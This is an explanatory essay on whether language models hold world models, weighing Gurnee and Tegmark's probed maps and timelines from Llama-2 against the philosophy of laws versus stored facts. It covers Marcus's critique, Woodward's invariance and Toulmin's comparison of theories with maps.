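# Static maps and lawful dynamics as evidence of world models in language models

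## The dispute over whether a map is a world model

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Some researchers think that this also gives them a world model, an internal representation of the world that the text is about. Others deny it, and part of the disagreement arises because the term covers very different achievements. To place Lagos correctly, at about 6.5 degrees north and 3.4 degrees east, a model needs to get a fact right, but to predict where a planet absent from all its training data will be next month, it has to calculate the answer.

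The position of Lagos is fixed, and a system can store it as a separate entry beside the positions of Cairo and Lima. A store in which no entry helps to find another is a lookup table. A planet's position next month depends on where the planet is now, how fast it is moving and what pulls on it. The rule that connects these quantities is a law, because it must also hold for planets that nobody has observed. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) takes a similar contrast from the history of astronomy. Kepler's laws of motion made it possible to predict where the planets would appear in the sky. Newton's law of gravitation, decades later, also applied to cannonballs, the tides and satellite launches.

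The best-known maps from language models are the same kind of evidence as the Lagos example. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered the latitudes and longitudes of places, and the dates of people and events, from the numbers that language models compute internally. The dispute is over how far such a finding supports the claim that a model has learned how the world works.

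### Reading a map out of a network

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Gurnee and Tegmark studied Meta's Llama-2 language models, where this list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

None of these numbers carries a label. To find out whether they contain information about location, Gurnee and Tegmark ran the name of each place through the model and saved the activations at the name's last token. They then fitted a linear probe, here a linear regression that predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations. The fitting procedure looks for the table of weights W that minimises

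‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A holds the activations for one place, and the matching row of Y holds its true coordinates. The first term measures how wrong the predictions are. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in its training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe is then judged by its predictions for places that were not used to fit it.

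The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A probe scores 1 if it locates every place exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average location. On places around the world, a probe of the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.91.

The probe has to be simple. Jacob Andreas explains in his 2024 summer school lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, that a deep network used as the probe might work out the answer itself, so its success would be little evidence about the language model. A probe that only computes a weighted sum is much less able to work out the answer on its own.

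Coordinates suit this method because researchers can look up the correct values in any atlas. But they are only a partial ground truth. A researcher can score a representation against them but cannot search the network for a law that generates them, because no formula derives the position of Lagos from that of Cairo.

### How things are and how they change

The idea of a world model is older than language models. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry small-scale models of reality in their minds and use them to try out actions before taking them. A 2025 explainer in Quanta Magazine compares a world model to a snow globe that an AI system carries inside itself, which leaves open whether the model includes motion.

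The dispute is usually framed in terms of *state* and *dynamics*. A system's state consists of the facts at a given moment that are enough to determine what can happen next. In chess, these are mainly the positions of the pieces and whose turn it is. The dynamics are the rule by which one state leads to the next, which in chess is the rules for moving. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes this relation as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S is the state, A is an action and f is the dynamics.

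Researchers disagree about whether a world model needs both a static map and lawful dynamics. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats dynamics as the core of a world model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action. The survey also warns that researchers in different fields judge world models by such different standards that their reports of progress often can't be compared. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of networks, often accept a representation of the state alone as a world model. Gurnee and Tegmark's maps contain positions but no rule for how they change, so they may be world models in the interpretability sense but not in the survey's.

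Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give an exact definition for the state sense. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image (they call this the observation function, α), and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the image into activations. The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. A person could describe that position directly from the room, by some simple function φ₁. Alternatively, one can go through the camera and the network to the activations and read the position off there with another simple function g, such as a linear probe. The network contains the world model if both routes arrive at the same answer:

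φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means that functions are applied in order from right to left. Both φ₁ and g must be simple, because an unrestricted g could perform the whole computation itself, and almost any network would then pass. The match may be approximate, since real networks are rarely exact.

Further conditions screen out trivial cases. A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. It counts as *emergent* only if no simple function could read it from the output, which rules out a network whose task is to report the quantity being modeled. It counts as *causal* only if the representation predictably affects the network's output. Researchers test this by intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on product reviews in which a single neuron tracked the writer's sentiment.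 Its discoverers made the network write negative text by fixing that neuron at zero and positive text by fixing it at one.

On this approach, a system needs more than correct behaviour to count as having a world model. A programmer could easily write a program that predicts every next board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program would never make a mistake, but Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say it has a model of the game.

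The geographic maps fit the basic formula well, with the linear probe in the role of g, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone has yet shown that the maps are learned. Counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough linear model of geography, so the map may already have been in the data. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem for systems that move. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that a long enough series of readings of a single quantity usually contains a complete, though distorted, copy of the system's state. For a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, five successive readings are normally enough. A network could therefore hold the full state of a moving system simply because its input did.

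*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model in the dynamic sense, as a "compression modeling of the state transition processes of the physical world" under finite computing resources. Because no machine can match the computation that nature performs, the model has to be a shorter description that keeps causal and physical regularities and discards details such as lighting and texture. A list of city coordinates doesn't meet this definition because it contains no transitions. A text-only language model wouldn't meet it either, however well it modeled mechanics, because the team also requires a world model to handle every kind of sensory data. The requirement to compress transitions is much more relevant to the difference between facts and laws than the requirement to handle all sensory data.

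Transitions alone are a weak requirement for a world model, since every language model can easily meet it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) shows this by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The transition then consists of appending the token to the text, which the paper itself calls trivial.

The distinction between state and dynamics also doesn't match the distinction between stored facts and laws. The tic-tac-toe program gets every transition right, but it stores each one separately. A network could likewise store each city's coordinates as a separate entry, write them into its activations in a form that a linear probe can read, and use them when it produces text. It could then satisfy all of Li and colleagues' conditions with a lookup table. Only the word "compression" in the Shanghai definition concerns how a system stores information, and the definition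 gives no way to measure it.

### From lookup table to simulator

In his July 2024 essay "Language Models, World Models, and Human Model-Building", and in a lecture a month later, Andreas treats being a model as a matter of degree. The degree depends on which questions the model can answer and how much work its user has to do to get the answers. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes the essay's scale, which runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets, turned by a crank) to a simulator. The examples here are models of the solar system, taken from Andreas's lecture and Mitchell's summary.

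| Kind of model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Any question whose answer it stores | Any other question |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery | When will the planets next stand in a straight line? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had five per cent more mass? |
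| Gravitational simulator | The question about the heavier Sun, and those above | None of these, but it costs the most to build, set up and run |

A map does better in this comparison than the word "static" might suggest. Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset contains 39,585 places. Two coordinates for each place, 79,170 numbers in all, are enough to calculate the distance between any of about 783 million pairs, though the map lists none of those distances. Andreas thinks maps are worth having because they can be used to answer many questions that nobody worked out in advance. The positions themselves are still separate entries, so knowing 39,584 of them is not enough to work out the last.

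The orrery is a harder case for both sides. It has dynamics, and its user can find the date of the next eclipse, but it contains no law of gravitation. Its maker built the orbits into the gears, so finding out what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places requires calculating the new orbits elsewhere and rebuilding the machine. A system can therefore predict change correctly, within the range its maker allowed for, without any rule that would apply to another set of planets.

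Andreas places language models between maps and orreries when they generate text ordinarily, and higher on the scale when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell classes the findings about place names as maps. Language models' ability to track who is doing what in a story seems to her more like an orrery, and she knows of little evidence for detailed causal simulation. Both judgements predate today's strongest systems, but the scale does not depend on either judgement.

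### The claim and Marcus's reply

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". In a revised version, they concluded more modestly that the models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They also stated that representations of space and time are not themselves a dynamic causal world model, although a more comprehensive model would need them.

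The revised abstract still presents the debate as a choice between superficial statistics and a coherent model of the process that generates the data, and it reports preliminary evidence for the model, although a map of cities is not a model of a process. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, quotes a wording of the paper in which the alternative to superficial statistics is "a set of more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world". This wording avoids the problem because a map can be such a set of representations.

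The modest claim rests on a real finding. Llama-2 was trained to predict text, not coordinates, yet a weighted sum of its activations gives the approximate position of places the probe was not fitted on. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Mitchell quotes, argues for expecting more than maps. He regards text as a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well must learn about the world that produced it. Andreas explains how this might work for a story. The world of the story passes through a series of states, and physical and social rules limit which state can follow which. The most reliable way to predict the next sentence is to infer the present state, run it forward and describe the result. If that is right, training on text pushes a network to learn dynamics as well as positions.

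Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of language models, responded to the first version. He had little doubt about the results, but he rejected the inference that a network represents location because something inside it correlates with location. Dallas and Austin appear together in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a system that tracks only which words occur together will end up with something like a map. Researchers had already extracted rough maps from text with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017. Barenholtz has since tested static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers computed from the words that occur near it, on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures. The embeddings recovered much of the same structure, though Llama-2 did considerably better.

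Marcus also passes on a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The published map puts some North American cities in the middle of the Atlantic. Davis suggests asking the language model how far one of them is from a city that the map places correctly. If the answer does not reflect the misplaced position, the model is not using the map, which is the result Davis expected.

The misplaced cities are weaker evidence than Marcus claims. The dots on the map are the probe's predictions, and an imperfect regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which for an American city generally means eastwards, into the ocean. The network may hold more accurate information than the probe recovers, in which case Davis's test would fail a network that uses its own map perfectly well. Davis also objects that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees whose ends never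 meet. This too may be a result of the probe, which Gurnee and Tegmark set up to predict longitude in that format.

Despite these objections, the test is right to require that a representation affect what the network does. One that does not is of little interest, whatever a probe can extract from it. Gurnee and Tegmark accept this, writing that a successful probe does not imply that the model uses the information.

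Marcus, however, requires more than a map that the network uses. In a later essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he defines a world model as a framework that a system uses to track what is happening in the world, and he criticizes language models for failing to keep such models up to date. A fixed map doesn't meet that standard, even if the network uses it constantly. This definition is compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's revised claim, since someone could accept the maps as a real ingredient of a world model and agree with Marcus that the rest is missing.

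### The argument in steps

The inference from a map to knowledge of how the world works needs several premises:

1. From a language model's activations, a linear probe predicts the coordinates of places, or the dates of people and events, that played no part in fitting it.
2. It succeeds because the network has learned a representation of those positions that goes beyond the word statistics in its input.
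3. The network uses this representation when it produces text.
4. A representation of how things are, if a network has learned it and uses it, is a world model.
5. A network that has a world model in this sense has also learned the rules by which the world changes.
6. Therefore the language model has learned how the world works.

Gurnee and Tegmark do not make the whole argument, and in their revised version they effectively disclaim premise 5. The phrase "literal world models" encouraged readers to assume that premise.

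Marcus does not contest premise 1, which is a measurement. He and Barenholtz question premise 2, as do Li and colleagues when they ask whether the maps are learned. Interventions can test premise 3. Premise 4 is a choice of definition, so no experiment will settle it. Li and colleagues accept something close to it, but the Shanghai team does not.

The remaining premise, premise 5, is that a network that has learned positions has also learned rules. Andreas's scale shows that this need not follow, since a perfect map of the solar system contains no information about how the planets move. Sutskever's argument gives a reason to expect that training on text will produce both, but a probe for coordinates does not test that expectation, because it would return the same R² whether a network had learned the laws of motion or only where things are.

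Evidence for premise 5 has to come from elsewhere, and the literature offers four criteria for telling stored facts from learned laws. The first is compression, which means that a law replaces many entries, as Newton's formula replaces a table of every planet's position on every night. The second is extrapolation, which requires correct answers outside the range of the training data, such as the position of the unfamiliar planet next month. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* describes work in which researchers at the two universities put a question of this sort to a network they had trained on orbits. The third is compositional structure, which means that the same rule works on new combinations of familiar parts. A rule for travelling north should apply from any city on the map and combine with a rule for travelling east. The fourth is counterfactual consistency, which requires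 answers to change consistently under a supposition. If the Sun were heavier, every orbit would have to change, and if Lagos lay on the Mediterranean, its distance from Cairo, its climate and its list of neighbours would have to change too.

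## What separates a law from a table of facts

Two true generalizations can have the same form and the same reach, though only one of them is a law. No sphere of gold is a mile wide, and no sphere of uranium is either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* pairs these examples. Nobody has ever put that much gold in one place, and the generalization about gold is true for no better reason than that. Uranium has a critical mass, the amount at which a chain reaction of splitting atoms sustains itself, so a growing sphere would blow itself apart long before it was a mile across. (The example needs enriched uranium, since the natural metal cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself at any size.)

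Both generalizations cover the whole universe, so scope doesn't separate them. A law can even mention a particular place. In the encyclopedia's version, Galileo's law of free fall is that bodies falling freely on Earth accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared.

### Lawlike and accidental generalizations

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman used "lawlike" for generalizations that would be laws if they were true, and he contrasted them with accidental ones. One case of a lawlike generalization is evidence about other cases. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity, for example, is a reason to expect the next piece to conduct. Accidental generalizations lack this connection between cases, so finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to expect the same of the man beside him. The entries in a lookup table are unconnected in the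 same way.

Goodman also considered what would have been true in cases that didn't happen. Even if all the coins in his pocket on VE Day were silver, it doesn't follow that a penny would have been silver if he had put it there. But because copper conducts electricity, this wooden spoon would have conducted electricity if it had been copper.

To work out what would have happened if one fact had been different, a person has to decide which other truths to keep. People keep the laws and give up the accidental truths. An encyclopedia article, *Laws, Scientific*, illustrates this with Bill Gates. If he had wanted a gold cube of more than a cubic mile, there would have been one, but he could not have produced a copper object that insulates, however much he wanted one. Scientists can also work out what conditions on Earth would be like if it were ten times nearer to the Sun, because the laws still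 hold in the supposed case. They can calculate, for example, that Earth would receive a hundred times as much sunlight.

This describes the difference without explaining it, because we must already know which truths are laws to know which to keep. David Lewis proposed that the laws are the general truths in the simplest and most informative summary of all the facts, so identifying them becomes a problem of compression.

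Goodman's best-known example shows that evidence alone doesn't settle which generalizations are laws. Call something "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which disagree about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because they have long used that word in successful predictions. Any learner, human or machine, needs some such preference before its data can favour one rule over another.

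### Laws and initial conditions

Wigner (1963), in *Events, Laws of Nature, and Invariance Principles*, his Nobel lecture in physics, gave the name "laws of nature" to the regularities that physics tries to uncover. He called whatever the laws leave open "initial conditions". A ball thrown straight up is a simple case. Its height after t seconds, ignoring air resistance, is

h(t) = h₀ + v₀t − ½gt²

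The law supplies the form of the equation, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The starting height h₀ and starting speed v₀ can have any values, and the law does not determine which ones the thrower chose.

*Classic texts* (Brading and Castellani, 2009) reprints a passage in which Wigner calls the division between laws and initial conditions an artifice. The world is too complicated to understand completely, so people blame its complexity on something they call accidental, and what remains is simple enough to have laws. *Initial conditions in cosmology and statistical physics* (Layzer, 2010) quotes Wigner's suggestion that a minimal set of initial conditions permits no exact relations between its elements. A list of a ball's mass, speed and energy of motion is not minimal, because the energy follows from the other two. Once all such redundant entries are removed, no remaining entry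 can be calculated from the rest.

Geography belongs with the initial conditions, because the laws of physics would be the same if Lagos lay two hundred kilometres further east. Positions do follow loose patterns, though. Large cities tend to lie on coasts and rivers, and a place with a Portuguese name is more likely to be in Brazil than in Norway. Someone who knew only these tendencies could guess the coordinates of an unfamiliar town much better than chance, without knowing any law that determines its location.

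### Invariance as a matter of degree

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that most of the generalizations scientists use to explain things don't fit well on either side of Wigner's division or Goodman's. He asks whether a generalization is invariant rather than whether it is a law. An invariant generalization would still hold if something changed the quantities it relates.

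The change has to be what Woodward calls an intervention. If a generalization connects X to Y, an intervention on X gives it a new value for which the generalization predicts a new value of Y. The intervention may affect Y only through X, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. Woodward's example is a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the reading and also brings storms, so the reading predicts the weather well. But if we choose the reading with a random number generator and nail the needle there, storms come and go as before, and the connection between reading and storm disappears. By contrast, if we heat a gas in a sealed, rigid container, its pressure rises as the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts.

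Woodward gives his own example of coins in a pocket. Suppose that every coin in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 was a dime. That generalization would have survived changes in the position of Mars or the leadership of China, but so would any other truth about the pocket. The relevant test is a change to something the generalization mentions. A penny put into the pocket would not become a dime. The generalization fails under every intervention, so it falls below Woodward's threshold.

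Relationships that pass the test can hold under a wider or narrower range of conditions. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of its gas pedal on a flat, dry road. A driver can use the result to control the car, so it passes the test. But it no longer holds on a hill, in a headwind or after a change to the engine, whereas the laws of thermodynamics hold in all these cases. Similarly, the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size of gas molecules and the attraction between them, holds under conditions where the ideal gas law breaks down.

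These comparisons are easy because the wider range contains the narrower one. Where neither range contains the other, Woodward relies on judgements about which changes matter in a given science. Physicists want fundamental laws to hold across places and times, while economists care more about whether a generalization holds when prices and information change. Lawlikeness in this sense comes in degrees that can't all be ranked on a single scale.

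Invariance is also different from coverage. A formula for the force of one kind of spring could hold however far anyone stretched it, even if the universe contained only one such spring. Background radiation at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero fills every region of the universe, but Woodward doesn't count this generalization as invariant. It doesn't relate a change in one thing to a change in another, and it seems to depend very sensitively on conditions in the early universe.

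Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, add a case that bears directly on lookup tables. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration by h = at², where a is about 4.9 when h is in metres and t in seconds. They alter the formula so that it is right at chosen heights and wrong between them:

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

At each listed height one of the brackets is zero, so the altered formula reduces to the original law. For example, a body falls from 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres in one, two and three seconds, and the altered formula gives all three times exactly. For a fall of 10 metres it gives about 18.5 seconds, when the correct answer is 1.4. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that such a formula explains nothing, and they suggest requiring an explanatory relationship to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. By that standard,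 a system can give correct answers at any number of isolated points without having a law.

### Toulmin's comparison of theories with maps

Stephen Toulmin gave the best reason to doubt that maps and laws are very different. In *The Philosophy of Science* (1953), he proposed that a physical theory is more like a map than a system of axioms. He was arguing against the view then dominant in the philosophy of science. As the philosophy blog Extinct (2024) describes it, that view held that theories are systems of axioms, laws are unrestricted generalizations, and explaining something means deducing it from them.

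A surveyor measures a limited number of angles and distances and draws a map, from which anyone can read off indefinitely many others that nobody measured. Suppose the surveyor lays out a baseline ten kilometres long and sights a mountain from both ends, at angles of 60 and 70 degrees to the line. The third angle of the triangle must be 50 degrees, so the mountain is 10 × sin 70° ÷ sin 50°, or about 12.3 kilometres, from the end with the 60-degree angle. Once the mountain is on the map, the map also gives its distance and direction from every other point on it. Toulmin thought that physicists do something similar. They find a way to represent phenomena, such as drawing light rays as straight lines, and then use the drawing to work out the length of a wall's shadow.

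Toulmin is surely right that a map is much more than a list of facts. But the new statements a surveyor derives from it depend on both measurements of one particular landscape and trigonometry, which turns those measurements into distances and works for any triangle. A surveyor who moves to another island can use the same trigonometry but has to take new measurements. Likewise, an astronomer who turns to another star can use Newton's law again but has to measure new positions, speeds and masses. Toulmin's comparison therefore works best between a whole map, including both its measurements and its geometry, and a law together with its initial conditions.

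Even then, the drawing of the wall and its shadow lets one work out the effect of a change, while an ordinary map does not. Lowering the Sun in the drawing makes the shadow longer by a definite amount. The map shows how far a village is from the river, but not where the river will run after a flood.

### Hard cases

**City coordinates and geometry.** The distance between two cities can be calculated from their coordinates with a formula for distances on a sphere. For Lagos and Cairo it is about 3,900 kilometres. If Lagos were ten degrees further east, it would be about 3,200, and the distances from Lagos to other cities would change accordingly. Geometry therefore supports suppositions, which the coordinates alone do not. But the change in distances is part of what it means to move a city, whereas Woodward's interventions concern one quantity that causes a change in another. A system that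 can work out the distance between cities it has never seen mentioned together has a general rule and so is more than a lookup table, but the rule doesn't describe change.

Wellington defeated Napoleon at Waterloo on Sunday, 18 June 1815. No rule gives that date, so anyone who doesn't know it has to look it up. But the weekday of the battle's 200th anniversary can be calculated from the original weekday. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, so a date falls one weekday later each year, plus one more for each leap day in between. Years divisible by four are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400, which gives 49 leap days between 1815 and 2015. The weekday therefore moves on by 200 + 49 = 249 days, or 35 weeks and four days, so the anniversary fell on a Thursday.

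Calendar arithmetic looks more lawlike than geometry because it concerns time, but less lawlike because people invented it and can change it. Pope Gregory XIII introduced the leap-year exception for century years in 1582. The Battle of Hastings took place on Saturday, 14 October 1066, in the calendar used at the time, but today's rule makes that date a Sunday. The rule works for any date within its range, including dates nobody has written down, and fails outside it. Calendar arithmetic is best grouped with geometry, as a way of reading relations off a timeline, and it has no bearing on what happened on the dates.

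**Kepler and Newton.** Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Hempel (1958) classes Kepler's laws as empirical uniformities. The ellipse of Mars, taken by itself, is a very economical record of where Mars goes, and it is no help with Venus. Kepler's third law does better. If T is a planet's period in years and a is its average distance from the Sun, in units of Earth's distance, then

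T² = a³

A planet four times as far out as Earth would take eight years to go round, whether or not such a planet exists. This is enough to pass Woodward's threshold. The weakness is in what the formula leaves out. For a circular orbit of radius r, Newton's law of gravitation and his second law of motion together give

T² = 4π²r³ / GM

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Sun. Kepler's formula has the Sun's mass hidden in its choice of units. Newton's has it as a variable, so it can answer the question about a heavier Sun that defeated the orrery. With five per cent more mass in the Sun, an Earth circling at the same distance would complete its year in about 356 days. Newton's formula also covers the moons of Jupiter once M is Jupiter's mass, while a follower of Kepler would have to measure a new constant for them.

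Hitchcock and Woodward describe the same step from Galileo's law of free fall to Newton's. Galileo's law takes the Earth's mass and radius for granted and would fail on Mars, while Newton's includes them as quantities that can vary. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest this may be the most fundamental way one explanation can be deeper than another. This difference also means we cannot tell from accurate predictions of the existing planets which of the two sets of laws a predictor uses.

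The outline of Africa formed according to physical laws, as continents drifted apart, rivers carried sediment to the sea, and waves wore away the rock. But the outline is not itself a law, because the same laws acting on a slightly different early Earth would have produced a different coast. Like the background radiation, the coastline depends on how things started, and explaining it requires a great many facts about earlier states.

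However, there are two ways to store the facts about a coast. One is to store the outline as a line on a map, and the other is to store the height of the land and sea floor, together with the rule that the sea covers all connected ground below its surface. Both give today's coastline, but only the second can give the coastline if the sea falls by 120 metres, to roughly its level at the height of the last ice age, when people could walk from France to Britain. So one cannot classify knowledge by its subject, because the same coastline can be stored as a line or worked out from a rule, and only a change in sea level shows which.

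### Table, map and law

These cases suggest a distinction between three ways to hold knowledge, according to what a system can work out beyond the answers it stores.

| | What it holds | What it can answer beyond its entries | What follows from changing one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Separate answers | Nothing | Nothing, even if other entries now contradict it |
| Map | Positions in a common space or on a timeline, with a rule for comparing them | How any two items on it are related | The item's relations to all the others change, and nothing else does |
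| Law | A relation between quantities that can vary, which needs initial conditions to give a result | Cases that nobody has recorded, including supposed ones | Whatever depends on the item changes by a definite amount, within the law's range |

Moving one city on Gurnee and Tegmark's map would change all its distances to other places at once, while in a table of distances someone would have to correct each one separately. Working out the moved city's new climate would take some knowledge of how climate depends on latitude, sea and wind, which neither the map nor the table contains.

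Most laws in this sense are not fundamental laws of physics. Haavelmo's gas pedal would qualify as a narrow one, and so would an orrery, since turning the crank moves every planet to the right place for the new date. Saying that a system has learned a law is therefore not very informative unless we also say which changes the rule holds under, such as a new starting position for the same planet, a planet at a new distance, or a star of a different mass.

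## Maps and timelines read out of language models

The maps that began the dispute come from six lists in which Gurnee and Tegmark collected 186,669 items, each with a location or date that anyone can check. Three lists contain places, one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures with their years of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and New York Times headlines with their publication dates.

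Most of these items probably appeared in a language model's training data. The world list includes only places whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, and the historical figures are the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. Gurnee and Tegmark also removed some easy clues. About a quarter of the place names ended in a state or province, as "Dallas County, Iowa" does, so they changed such names to "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid taking their measurement on the word "Iowa". They kept all of an artist's works together in either the probe's training set or its test set, because the date of one Queen song is a good guide to the date of another.

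Llama-2 processes text from left to right, so they took the activations at the last token of each name, the first point at which the network has processed the whole name. They then fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and each list using ridge regression, the penalised regression described earlier.

The probes on Llama-2-70B, the largest of the three Llama-2 models, reached an R² of 0.911 for places in the world, 0.864 for the United States and 0.359 for New York City. The scores for time were 0.835 for historical figures, 0.885 for songs, films and books, and 0.746 for headlines. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

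A probe that can compute more than a weighted sum raised the score for world places only to 0.926 and did worse on New York. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, although putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score. Llama-2 therefore seems to compute something about a place's position whenever the name appears, even when the text doesn't require it.

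### A map assembled from countries

A probe can score highly even if the network doesn't arrange places in space. Suppose the network has only a separate on–off signal for each country. The probe could assign France's signal a latitude of 46 degrees, Kenya's a latitude of about zero, and so on, which would put every place in the middle of its country. The result would look like a map of the world, but all of its geometry would come from the true coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe.

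Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves, and Barenholtz has since tested it with a predictor that receives only each place's true country and always guesses the average position of that country's places. The predictor reached an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2-70B's headline score of 0.911, so that score is no evidence that the model represents location more finely than by country.

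To test the objection that the network has only separate country signals, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes on data that left out one whole country. If the objection were right, a probe fitted without France would have no weight for the French signal and would place Lyon near the average of all other places. They scored the result by proximity error, which for Lyon is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lyon than Lyon's own predicted position is. A perfect score is 0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

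They did the same with the other lists, leaving out a state, a borough, a century, a decade or a year at a time. These are the average errors for Llama-2-70B:

| List | Block left out | Error with the block included in fitting | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
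| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

For the world map, the error more than doubles but stays far below chance. The probes tend to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has learned some spatial arrangement of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees.

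The test counts against the simplest version of the objection. But Gurnee and Tegmark concede that the network could have a hierarchy of on–off signals for regions that don't follow national borders. A signal for Mediterranean places, for example, would help a probe fitted on Spain and Italy to locate Marseille. They conjecture that the network uses something like a mesh, representing each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. With enough reference points, a set of regions differs from a coordinate system only in how finely it locates places.

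The timelines barely get worse when a century is left out of the probe's training data. This is not very impressive, because the missing century usually lies between two that were included, so the probe only has to interpolate.

Two further results suggest that the maps aren't just a product of the probe. Probes fitted without one kind of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that kind, with an average error of 0.147, compared with 0.113 when it was included. Some individual neurons in Llama-2 also respond to location or date, even without a probe. Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on one of these, a time neuron.

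### New to the probe, familiar to the network

All these tests withhold items only from the data used to fit the probe. Meta had already trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens of text. When a probe fitted without Lyon puts the city in the right place, it is reading the activations of a model whose training text almost certainly mentioned Lyon many times.

Suppose a clerk has memorised an atlas and writes down positions in a private code. A visitor who compares half of the coded entries with a printed atlas can work out the code and then read the other half. This shows that the clerk memorised the other half too and used the same code throughout. It doesn't show that the clerk could work out the position of a town missing from the atlas.

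The positions of other cities don't determine the position of a held-out city, so the probe's success on such cities is evidence that the network has stored their positions rather than inferred them. The common code still has some value because it makes the stored positions a map and not just a table.

The pattern of errors also suggests that the models have stored the locations. Newton's formula works as well for an obscure asteroid as for Jupiter, once someone has measured the asteroid's position and velocity. The probes do worst on New York City, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because most of the bridges, schools and housing projects on that list are obscure. The city is also small, so a good score there requires much greater precision. They found much less accurate maps in the Pythia models, which were trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, and suspect that the amount of text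 is the reason.

Some of the success, however, comes from clues in the names themselves, such as the language they come from, rather than from a stored position for each place. Barenholtz measured this effect using the vectors that Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model, assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. Averaged over the tokens of a name, these vectors gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A network could use such clues to guess the position of a town it had never read about, which would be a kind of inference, but not inference from a law.

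### Maps from word counts

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) made one of the early maps from text, using 50 large American cities and samples from three mid-1990s newspapers. They hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together."

For each newspaper, they counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph and compressed the resulting table to 300 numbers per word. They then measured how similar these numbers were for each of the 1,225 pairs of cities. Finally, they arranged the cities on a plane using multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. In the Wall Street Journal map, one axis correlated with longitude at 0.61 and the other with latitude at 0.32. The correlations for the other two newspapers were between 0.29 and 0.44.

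The resulting maps are crude, but the method is more convincing than a probe in one respect. Louwerse and Zwaan used coordinates only to check the result, so the arrangement of the cities came entirely from the newspapers. Without coordinates, though, such a map has no fixed orientation. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that the text statistics fit a map equally well if north and south, or east and west, are reversed. The Llama-2 probes show a similar weakness when they get a missing country's direction right but its position wrong.

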